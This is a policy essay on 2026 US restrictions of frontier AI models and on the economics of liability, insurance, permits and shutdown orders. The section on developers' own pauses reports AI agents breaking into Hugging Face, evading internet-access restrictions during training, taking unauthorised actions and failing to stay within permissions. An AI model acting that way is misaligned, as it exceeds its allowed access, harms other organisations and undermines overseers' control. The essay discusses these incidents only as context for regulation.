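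The Fable withdrawal led Anthropic to block the technique, but it might have done so without an order, since developers routinely improve their safeguards while a model is on sale. On the public evidence, the GPT-5.6 preview may have made people somewhat safer, while the Fable withdrawal did much more harm than good.

Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says such restrictions could also slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. The delays were short. If the American lead is six months, 19 days is about a tenth of it, and both companies could continue their research in the meantime. Lost trust may be the bigger problem. Legion's Canadian developers lost their main tool overnight, and foreign companies that saw this have a new reason to prefer models, including Chinese ones, whose weights they can keep on their own computers.

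### No standard to meet

People with very different politics have criticised how the government made these decisions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a think tank that generally favours lighter regulation, argues that the supposedly voluntary testing programme was an involuntary licensing system. Its main complaint is that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, reaches a similar conclusion but worries more about presidential power.

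Anthropic's experience supports the complaint about standards. It says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours helping to test Fable's safeguards before launch. The government still restricted the model three days after launch because of one technique. Anthropic argued that if officials recalled every model with a similar weakness, companies could release almost nothing new. It supports a government power to block releases, but wants that power to follow a transparent process that Congress has written into law.

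Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect, because outsiders can't tell a legitimate restriction from an abusive one if officials never give their reasons. The Center for American Progress warns that under a secret system, a president could give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or hold back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which his family has invested. These examples are hypothetical, and the think tank concedes that another administration might legitimately have restricted Mythos too.

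Officials sent Anthropic a legal order and OpenAI a request, but this difference doesn't prove favouritism. Bove relays a Politico report that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Officials may have treated the companies differently because OpenAI agreed and Anthropic didn't. This would still support the critics' argument that the system was not really voluntary. Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, had asked what would stop the government from doing the same to a company like OpenAI, which limited its launch three days after Legion sued.

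The White House framework that was supposed to bring order to these controls has not resolved the critics' objections. In late July it was still unclear how the review would work and which models it would cover (Hess 2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*). The White House said it had met its August 1 deadline, but it would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). On October 13, Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress article, still didn't know which models the framework covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

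Some companies may have a copy of the standard and find it useful. But if only the largest developers can read it, new competitors would be at a disadvantage, and the public couldn't check whether officials apply it equally.

By early December the administration was focusing more on the companies' internal controls. At a meeting on December 3, the companies that had signed the White House accord agreed to announce by the end of the month how they would keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Reuters reports that they also committed to minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, and would aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. None of these steps requires official permission to release a model. But Commerce's legal powers have not changed since June, so the accord doesn't protect a developer from another letter.

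### Pauses that the developers chose

Within weeks of the June restrictions, OpenAI and Anthropic began holding back their own work. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28.

Anthropic disclosed around the start of September that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of the training had resumed by then. Anthropic had also stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The cause was three incidents, disclosed in July, in which its models took unauthorised actions.

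OpenAI went further in September. After an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training, the company said it would pause most work in which its most capable models use tools. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions.

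| Decision | Who made it | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Commerce Department, then Anthropic | Public access | 19 days |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | General release | 13 days |
| OpenAI's August pause | OpenAI | Some training before release | Two weeks |
| Anthropic's summer pause | Anthropic | Higher-risk training | Several weeks |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | A planned public release | No fixed period |

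A pause in training can delay a release by less time than the pause itself if the company uses it for tests it would have had to run anyway, or by more if work has to be repeated when training resumes. Only the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra directly changed a planned release. Even so, the developers' own decisions seem to have delayed frontier work at least as much as the government's did.

The June restrictions concerned what customers might do with a finished model, but the July incidents happened while developers were training or testing models, so controls on release would not have prevented them. OpenAI and Anthropic could see what their agents had done and stop only the work that caused the trouble, while Commerce's letter cut off everyone's access to two models.

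These pauses are some evidence that developers will hold back dangerous models without a government veto, especially in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra, where OpenAI gave up a planned launch because of its own test results. But both companies acted after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and they already knew that the government could restrict a model overnight. They may also have wanted to avoid lawsuits. Nobody can tell how cautious they would have been without those pressures. Because the pauses came after the harm, they are also less reassuring about a disaster that comes without earlier warning.

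### Why a permit statute would be a different test

There was no permit for Anthropic or OpenAI to apply for in June. Officials had no published standard, no deadline and no duty to explain their decisions to a judge. They restricted Fable after people had started using it, rather than reviewing it and refusing permission before launch. The episode is therefore good evidence of what officials may do with broad discretion, but poor evidence of how a carefully written permit law would work.

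Supporters of permits shouldn't cite GPT-5.6 as proof that approval takes only 13 days. An agency that had to examine every frontier model and write down its reasons could take much longer, or it could cause no delay if it worked alongside the developers' own testers. Opponents can't assume that decisions under a permit law would be as secretive as those in June, since Congress could require the agency to publish its standards and the reasons for each refusal.

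Some lessons from Fable do carry over. The government can withdraw a model within hours if the developer runs it as an online service. A limited restriction can also become a total one if the developer can't separate the users it covers from everyone else. A permit law that treated customers differently by nationality would have the same problem unless developers had time to build the necessary checks.

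The technical judgment behind the letter may also have been wrong. If Anthropic's tests were sound, officials withdrew a model for doing something that much weaker models could also do. An agency with a statutory deadline could make the same mistake, but it would at least have to show the developer its evidence. The developer could reply by running the test on other models, as Anthropic did, and a court could then consider both sides.

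A permit law would also need officials who can test frontier models properly. América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, a Spanish version of an AP report from November, describes a Commerce Department testing centre that had lost staff and had no permanent head. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Members of Congress had asked why it stopped publishing its safety findings, and two former officials said the White House had asked the centre to report informally to a White House office. If several companies submitted models in the same month, a centre this small might have to approve some models without testing them properly to meet a statutory deadline.

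## When to charge for a risky release and when to forbid it

Liability can persuade a developer to hold back a dangerous model only if it sometimes delays releases. It might still make models safer without delaying them, for example by leading developers to watch their customers more closely. Supporters of liability can more easily defend the claim that it delays a release only when the benefits of waiting outweigh the losses. That is true if the developer keeps all the benefits of its model, judges the risk correctly and expects to pay for all the harm. If any of these conditions fails, the claim can be badly wrong.

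### One release, two sizes of harm

Suppose that releasing a model brings a benefit B, all of which goes to its developer, and has a probability p of causing harm H. Society gains from the release if B is greater than pH. The developer has assets worth A and would have to pay damages with probability q, because some victims never sue and others lose. It therefore expects to pay

p × q × min(H, A),

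where min(H, A) means the smaller of the harm and the developer's assets. It releases the model if B is greater than this amount.

Let B be $2 billion, p 1%, q one half and A $100 billion.

| | Harm of $10 billion | Harm of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of release | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Expected harm | $0.1 billion | $10 billion |
| Damages the developer expects to pay | $0.05 billion | $0.5 billion |
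| Better for society | Release | Hold back |
| What the developer does | Releases | Releases |

Liability works well for the smaller harm. The developer expects to pay only half of what it should, but releasing is still the right decision. For the larger harm, the developer can't lose more than it owns, so it goes ahead with a release that costs society $8 billion on average.

Making lawsuits succeed more often wouldn't solve this. If victims always won, the developer would expect to pay $1 billion and would still release the model. With q at one half, it would need assets of more than $400 billion before the threat of damages deterred it. Those assets would also have to keep their value after the disaster. Much of an AI company's value comes from the sales investors expect it to make, and those expectations might collapse long before a court ordered the company to pay.

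When the possible harm is $1 trillion, society should want the developer to hold back if the probability of that harm, p, is above 0.2%, but the developer holds back only if p is above 4%. If p is between these figures, even a developer that knows exactly how dangerous its model is will release it.

Developers usually choose when to release a model rather than whether to. If each month of further testing halves the probability of harm and costs $100 million in lost benefits, the developer should keep testing as long as another month prevents more than $100 million of expected harm.

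| Possible harm | Best delay for society | Delay the developer chooses |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | None | None |
| $100 billion | 3 months | 2 months |
| $1 trillion | 6 months | 2 months |

If the developer expected to pay for all the harm, it would choose the best delay in every row. In the last row it does not expect to, and it releases the model after two months, which costs society $0.7 billion on average. If a government could make the developer wait another four months, the same release would bring a gain of about $1.2 billion, so the government could prevent the loss without cancelling the release.

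Liability can also stop a worthwhile release when most of the benefit goes to people who pay the developer nothing, as often happens with published weights.

### What developers and officials know

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, argues in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) that the choice between damages and safety rules should depend on whether companies or officials know more about the risk, whether companies could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. He thinks liability is suited to typical accidents between neighbours or strangers, whereas serious dangers to health or the environment need direct rules.

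For a frontier model, some of these considerations favour liability and others favour regulation. The developer usually knows more about its model than officials do, which favours liability. But the developer couldn't pay for a catastrophe, and victims might never trace a cyberattack to published weights. Both problems favour regulation. Liability is normally cheaper to run, because courts act only after somebody has been hurt, whereas a regulator has to check everyone. There are so few frontier developers to check, however, that this saving is small compared with a possible loss of billions of dollars.

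*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) works out how best to combine damages and safety rules. In the model, a company weighs the same product of p, q and the smaller of the harm and its assets. The regulator can't tell how much harm each company might do, so it requires them all to spend the same amount on safety. This makes the safest companies spend too much and lets the most dangerous spend too little.

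In his numerical example, companies might cause anything from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm. Without liability, a regulator should require each company to spend $86.12 on safety, the right amount for one that might cause $55,000 of harm. If victims can also sue, the best requirement depends on how well lawsuits work.

| Company's assets | Chance that victims sue | Best required spending |
|---|---|---|
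| $80,000 | 90% | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | $86.12 |

In the first row, the threat of lawsuits makes most companies spend more than $70, so the rule affects only those that might cause less than about $13,000 of harm. The regulator can be lenient because liability already restrains the more dangerous companies. In the last row, liability is too weak to make any company spend more than the rule requires, so it adds nothing. If companies could always pay for the harm they caused and victims always sued, it would be best to have no rule.

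For frontier AI, this suggests combining liability with a light safety requirement as long as developers could pay for the worst plausible accident. The requirement should get stricter as models become capable of harm that nobody could pay for. Officials may also be better placed than Shavell's regulator, because there are few enough frontier models that a well-staffed agency could examine each one instead of treating harmless and dangerous models alike.

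Shavell also considers what happens when the regulator knows something that companies don't. If the danger is less than companies think, liability already makes them careful enough, and a safety rule would only add expense. If it is much greater than they think, regulation works better than liability, because even a company that would have to pay for all the harm it caused takes too little care. For example, intelligence agencies might know that a terrorist group has everything it needs for a biological weapon except the instructions. Regulation would lose this advantage if the agencies warned the developer, but Shavell assumes that such information is too complex or technical to pass on easily. Secrecy could also make it hard to share.

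### Weitzman on prices and quantities

Economists have studied a similar choice in pollution control, where a government can charge companies for polluting or limit how much they pollute. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), which shaped this debate, Weitzman argues that economists had too readily assumed that charging was better. The choice matters because officials don't know all the costs and benefits. If they did, they could get the same result either way.

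Suppose officials want a developer to spend more weeks testing its model. They can order a fixed number of weeks, or they can pay a reward for each week and let the developer choose. Each extra week costs the developer more than the one before, and each prevents less harm. Let c be the amount by which the cost of a week rises each time, and b the amount by which its benefit falls. Officials don't know exactly what testing costs, and σ² (sigma squared) measures the size of their typical error. The advantage of using a price over ordering a quantity is then approximately

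σ²(c − b) / 2c².

If c is greater than b, the price does better. If b is greater, the order does.

For example, let c be $10 million, b $2 million and the typical error $20 million a week. A developer responding to the price does two weeks less testing if it turns out to be $20 million a week more expensive than officials thought, and two weeks more if it is $20 million a week cheaper. Adjusting in this way saves an average of $20 million in costs, but it makes the amount of testing less predictable, which costs society $4 million. The price therefore has a net advantage of $16 million.

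If b is $40 million instead, the saving is the same, but the unpredictability costs $80 million because the two missing weeks leave a serious danger untested. The order is then $60 million better than the charge.

Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. The government could offer to pay for each flight and see how many airlines respond, but too few aircraft would mean disaster and extra ones would be useless. The government does better to order the number it needs, even if some of the airlines it chooses are not the cheapest.

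Slightly weakening some AI safeguards would probably increase the expected harm a lot. If a model's safeguards stop nearly all attempts to get help with a biological weapon, a slightly weaker version might let a determined group through, and one success could be enough for a catastrophe. A government would be wise to require the stronger version. Slightly weaker safeguards against bad tax advice, however, cause only slightly more mistakes. Charging developers for those mistakes lets each one find the cheapest way to reduce them.

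According to Weitzman's article, a price also works better when many companies have unrelated costs, because one company's surplus is then likely to offset another's shortfall. This counts against relying on prices for frontier AI, where developers are few and use similar methods. If safety work proves unexpectedly expensive, they may all cut back together.

A price also does worse if safety tends to be most expensive when it is most important. Suppose that whenever testing costs $20 million a week more than expected, it is also worth $10 million a week more, perhaps because the model has unfamiliar abilities. Since the extra cost exceeds the extra value, it would be best for society to cut testing by a little less than one week, but a developer responding to the price would cut it by two. In the first example, this would turn the price's $16 million advantage into a $4 million disadvantage.

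But damages differ somewhat from a price in Weitzman's sense because, as Shavell points out, a court sets them after the harm is done, whereas a government has to set a pollution tax before anyone knows how much harm the pollution will do. A developer that expected to pay for all the harm it caused would have its own reason to do those two missing weeks of testing, however steeply the danger rose without them. Weitzman's warning therefore applies to liability mainly when the developer can't pay, won't be sued or misjudges the risk, and it applies more directly to a fixed fee for each release.

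Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, applies the theory to climate change. A few years of carbon emissions add little to what is already in the atmosphere, so there is no sharp threshold within that time, and a tax works better than a limit. He also notes that a well-designed combination, such as a price with upper and lower limits on quantity, works better than either alone. A similar combination for AI would be a minimum safety standard for every frontier model, plus damages for any harm that still occurs.

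### Paying for harm or asking permission

*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) divides legal protection into three kinds, and the division also fits AI releases. Under a property rule, nobody may take what is yours unless you agree, and a court will order them to stop if they try. Under a liability rule, they may take it but must pay what a court says it was worth. If something is inalienable, you can't give it up even if you want to.

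Existing law applies a liability rule to risky models, under which a developer may release a model that endangers other people but pays if something goes wrong. Economists like such rules when bargaining is impractical. *Rethinking Legal Rights* (1986) explains that a liability rule lets the person who values something most obtain it without negotiating. No developer could negotiate with the millions of people its model might endanger, and if it needed everyone's consent, any one of them could block a useful release.

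But TOTM's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, a discussion of the article, adds that liability rules work best when a court can value the loss. They work much better for a stolen bank balance than for a pandemic. The people exposed to a catastrophic AI risk are too numerous to ask for consent, which favours a liability rule, but nobody can reliably price what they might lose, which favours a property rule.

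A release permit avoids the need for each person's consent, because officials accept or refuse the risk on everyone's behalf. They may do this badly, and they have little reason to consider people in other countries, who would face many of the same dangers. A permanent ban on superintelligence would treat human safety as inalienable, so no payment or public approval would allow a developer to go ahead while the ban remained in force.

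In his 1984 article *Prices and Sanctions*, the legal economist Robert Cooter made a related distinction between a price, which people pay for doing something permitted, and a sanction, which is a penalty for doing something forbidden. Officials should use a price if they know how much harm an activity does but not how much of it people should do, and a sanction if they can recognise acceptable conduct but can't value the harm. Damages for leaked customer records can work as a price. A developer that knowingly lets a model help with nerve gas deserves a sanction, because officials don't need to value the lives at stake to know that this is unacceptable.

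A small enough penalty is in effect a price for breaking the rule. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is legally a punishment, but a large developer could treat it as a modest fee for ignoring its own safety plan. A company that earns $20 billion a year, or about $55 million a day, might see even the $20 million a day proposed in the AI Kill Switch Act as a fee. Officials who want to stop a release need a penalty greater than what the release earns, or the power to block it directly.

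### Careless or merely dangerous

Strict liability, which Gabriel Weil favours, works like a price in Cooter's sense, whereas negligence works more like a sanction for carelessness. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that a negligence rule is better suited to disasters that would bankrupt the developer.

A developer with less than $1 trillion might have two ways to release its model, each with a 1% chance of disaster. A disaster would cause $1 trillion of damage with the first and $5 trillion with the second, which is more profitable. Under strict liability, the developer would lose everything in either disaster, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, a jury might find that a developer that chose the safer release had been careful and owed nothing.

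Ramakrishnan also gives figures for three safety programmes at a developer with $5 billion in assets, where a disaster would cause $200 billion of harm. Without any of the programmes, the chance of disaster is 2%. The last column of the table below assumes that the developer is strictly liable and certain to be sued.

| Programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Cost plus expected damages |
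|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for society, but under strict liability the developer chooses the basic one. Suppose instead that courts use negligence and treat the advanced programme as reasonable care. The developer then chooses the advanced programme, because it can spend $50 million and owe nothing after a disaster, which is less than the $60 million cost of the basic programme.

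Ramakrishnan thinks negligence liability also gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme, but on his own figures that incentive isn't strong enough. If courts demanded the comprehensive programme, the developer would have to spend $200 million to avoid liability, so it would do better to choose the basic programme and risk bankruptcy. A stricter legal standard would therefore make the model less safe. A law that made the comprehensive programme a condition of release would avoid this, because the developer would pay for the programme as long as the release earned more than $200 million.

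Ramakrishnan and Weil also disagree about whether negligence law applies to the decision to release a model. Weil expects courts to look only at the precautions a developer took. Ramakrishnan answers that courts already consider some products too dangerous to sell, however carefully they are made. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court said that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also doubts that a jury would sympathise with a developer that argued nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's behaviour. If he is right, ordinary negligence law can give developers a reason to hold back some models, but only if they could pay a large judgment.

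The developer's incentives can get even worse after a disaster. Ramakrishnan warns that a company facing damages it can't pay may "gamble for resurrection", taking more risks to try to earn enough to survive. If a developer with $100 billion already expects to owe $100 billion, another accident costs it nothing, and releasing its next model early might be its only chance of staying in business. Further damages can't deter such a company, so a government would need some power to stop it directly.

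### Punitive damages after a near miss

To deal with disasters that nobody could pay for, Weil would have courts award punitive damages, on top of compensation, after near misses.

In the trillion-dollar example at the start of this section, the developer expects to pay $0.5 billion and would hold the model back if it expected to pay more than $2 billion. Suppose the release also has a 10% chance of causing a near miss that does $50 million of harm and always leads to a successful lawsuit. Punitive damages of $15 billion for the near miss would add the missing $1.5 billion to the developer's expected payment. The developer could afford those damages, and the prospect of paying them would give it a reason to hold the model back before anything had gone wrong.

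American courts would probably not allow this award, however, because it would be 300 times the actual harm. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. An award of nine times the harm would be $450 million and would add only $45 million to the developer's expected costs. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court also ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company directly for harming people outside the case, a group that includes nearly everyone an AI catastrophe would have hurt.

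Existing law would also have to change because, as Ramakrishnan notes, courts award punitive damages for outrageous conduct, such as reckless indifference to other people's safety. A developer that had been reasonably careful would owe none after a near miss. Congress could instead create a fixed penalty for near misses, though the Constitution also forbids excessive fines.

Near-miss awards work better when near misses are common. If the chance of a near miss were 50% instead of 10%, an award of $3 billion would be enough. But awards this large would also give developers a powerful reason to hide near misses, so the law would also need a strong duty to report incidents. SB 53's reporting duty covers too few incidents to serve this purpose.

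### Insurance as a condition of release

Another fix is to make developers buy insurance before they release a model. Weil mentions that federal law could coordinate insurance requirements with liability. These requirements are most useful for small companies. If half of such claims succeed, a startup with $100 million in assets whose model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm expects to pay only $0.5 million in damages. If it had to insure against the full $10 billion, the premium would be at least $50 million. The startup would then have a good reason to make its model safer, if the insurer lowered the premium for safer models.

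Compulsory insurance changes a large developer's incentives much less unless the required cover exceeds its assets. A company with $100 billion in assets already stands to lose $10 billion if it causes that much harm, so requiring it to insure against that harm adds little except an insurer's inspection. In the trillion-dollar example, the policy would have to cover at least $400 billion to change the developer's decision. Full cover would cost at least $5 billion, more than the release is worth, so the developer would not go ahead.

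No insurer is likely to sell a policy that covers an AI catastrophe. Insurers work out premiums from past losses, and there has been no AI catastrophe. They also rely on customers having accidents at different times, but a single flaw in a popular model could harm thousands of customers at once. If the law required insurance that nobody would sell, it would amount to a ban. If only a few insurers would sell it, they would in effect decide which models were released, without having to explain their decisions as an agency would.

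The insurance market has been moving towards excluding AI harm from ordinary policies and covering it separately. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI harm in ordinary business liability policies. Armilla, a startup working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, has sold cover since 2025 for companies whose AI tools make costly mistakes. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of its sources put the amount much lower. Even $300 million would pay for only 0.03% of a trillion-dollar disaster. Insurance on this scale can help with chatbot lawsuits, but it can't make a developer take proper account of the risk of a catastrophe.

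### How nuclear power deals with the same problem

The United States faced a similar difficulty with nuclear power in the 1950s. Companies didn't want to build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them, and insurers wouldn't cover the worst case. So in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limited what the industry would have to pay for an accident.

The law now requires the operator of each large reactor to buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, all the operators contribute to a shared fund, up to roughly $166 million per reactor. Together, the insurance and the fund could provide about $16 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress would have to decide whether to give victims more.

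A shared fund for AI could help victims even if a small company caused the disaster. If five developers each promised $20 billion, $100 billion would be available. But the fund would do little to make that company more careful, and might make it less careful, because its rivals would pay most of the bill. Sharing the bill would also give developers a reason to watch each other. American nuclear operators already had a shared fund when they set up their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The fund probably wasn't their main reason, though, because they also feared that another accident would turn the public against all of them.

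The limit on liability was meant to get reactors built. The government uses licences to hold back dangerous ones, and nobody may run a commercial reactor without approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whatever insurance they have. Nuclear power is therefore a poor precedent for using liability instead of permits. The closest equivalent in AI would be a law that limited developers' liability and required approval for their models, and the limit would make approval more necessary.

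### When it pays not to look for danger

A developer decides how thoroughly to test its model before deciding when to release it. As Ramakrishnan warns, fear of lawsuits can discourage this testing, because the results may help victims prove their case.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, and victims would recover damages half the time. The developer expects to pay $50 million. Further tests would help it reduce the chance of harm to 0.6%, but the test records would raise the victims' chance of winning to 90%. The developer would then expect to pay $54 million. The tests would reduce expected harm by $40 million but cost the developer an extra $4 million, plus the price of running them, so a company that thinks only about money would not run them.

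Strict liability wouldn't remove this problem, because victims would still have to prove that the model caused their injuries. Ramakrishnan thinks it could even encourage developers to publish weights. An online service keeps records that might link the model to a cyberattack, while a developer that publishes its weights may never create such evidence. A court applying negligence might at least find that publishing the weights was careless, but under strict liability that choice would count against the developer only if it led to punitive damages.

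A reporting duty helps if it requires the tests and a developer that skips them loses more than it gains. In the example, the penalty would have to exceed $4 million plus the cost of the tests, and the developer would have to expect officials to catch it. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million wouldn't be enough by itself. A developer could also obey the law by running tests unlikely to find anything. Reporting duties therefore only partly answer the objection, and they do so better when someone outside the company chooses the tests.

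Ramakrishnan suggests making developers pay more if they don't look for risks. A developer that lost a lawsuit would pay extra damages if it had not tried to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired independent experts to look for such risks. After a catastrophe, its directors might have to pay personally if it had hired no such experts, or had not used a precaution that a comparable developer used. Personal liability is promising because directors can't escape it by letting the company go bankrupt, though they are even less able than companies to pay for a disaster.

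He doubts that these changes would be enough without regulation that applies before anyone is hurt. In 2024 he argued in the Wall Street Journal that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared and detailed rules might be premature. He now thinks such capabilities are appearing. His change of mind is reasonable because liability works best for harms that a company can pay for, and fewer of the worst risks now fit that description.

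### Choosing an instrument

Weil argues that officials can't agree on how risky a model is, but this matters most when their estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold for blocking its release. In the trillion-dollar example, blocking is right if the chance of disaster is above 0.2%. Officials who put the chance at 1% and 5% should therefore both block the release, despite their wide disagreement. If one official puts it at 0.01% and another at 10%, they have to settle who is right. For a harm of $10 billion, blocking is right only if the chance is above 20%, so officials should rarely interfere.

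A shutdown order may be enough for an online service. If officials could switch off the model quickly enough to limit the damage to $10 billion instead of $1 trillion, the release would be worthwhile again. They could not limit the damage this way if the weights were published, or if the model caused most of its harm on the first day.

The choice between requiring a permit for every model and having a power to block particular ones depends on how common dangerous models are. Suppose 100 models come up for release, each worth $2 billion. One has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and the others are harmless. A permit system that always catches the dangerous model saves $8 billion, which is the $10 billion of expected harm minus the model's $2 billion value. If the system also delays every harmless model by a month, at $100 million each, it costs $9.9 billion, more than it saves. Officials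 who block only models that someone has warned them about could save almost all of the $8 billion, if the warning comes in time.

If ten of the 100 models were dangerous, the permit system would save $80 billion and cost $9 billion. The power to block would save only about $40 billion if warnings came for half of the dangerous models. A permit system that takes a month is better than doing nothing if more than about one model in 80 is this dangerous. If the review runs alongside testing that the developer would do anyway, there is no delay, and permits are worth having even when dangerous models are much rarer, as long as officials seldom refuse a harmless model.

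| Instrument | Conditions under which it does better |
|---|---|
| Liability | The developer could pay for the harm, victims can trace it, and the developer understands the risk better than officials |
| Reporting duty | Developers would otherwise gain by not looking for danger, and someone outside the company can check and use what they report |
| Compulsory insurance | The developer is small, and insurers know enough about the harm to price it |
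| Shutdown order | The model runs online, and harm builds up slowly enough to interrupt |
| Power to block a release | The harm would be too large to pay for and hard to reverse, dangerous models are rare, and warnings are reliable |
| Permit for every frontier model | The harm would be too large to pay for, warnings are unreliable, and dangerous models are common or the review causes little delay |
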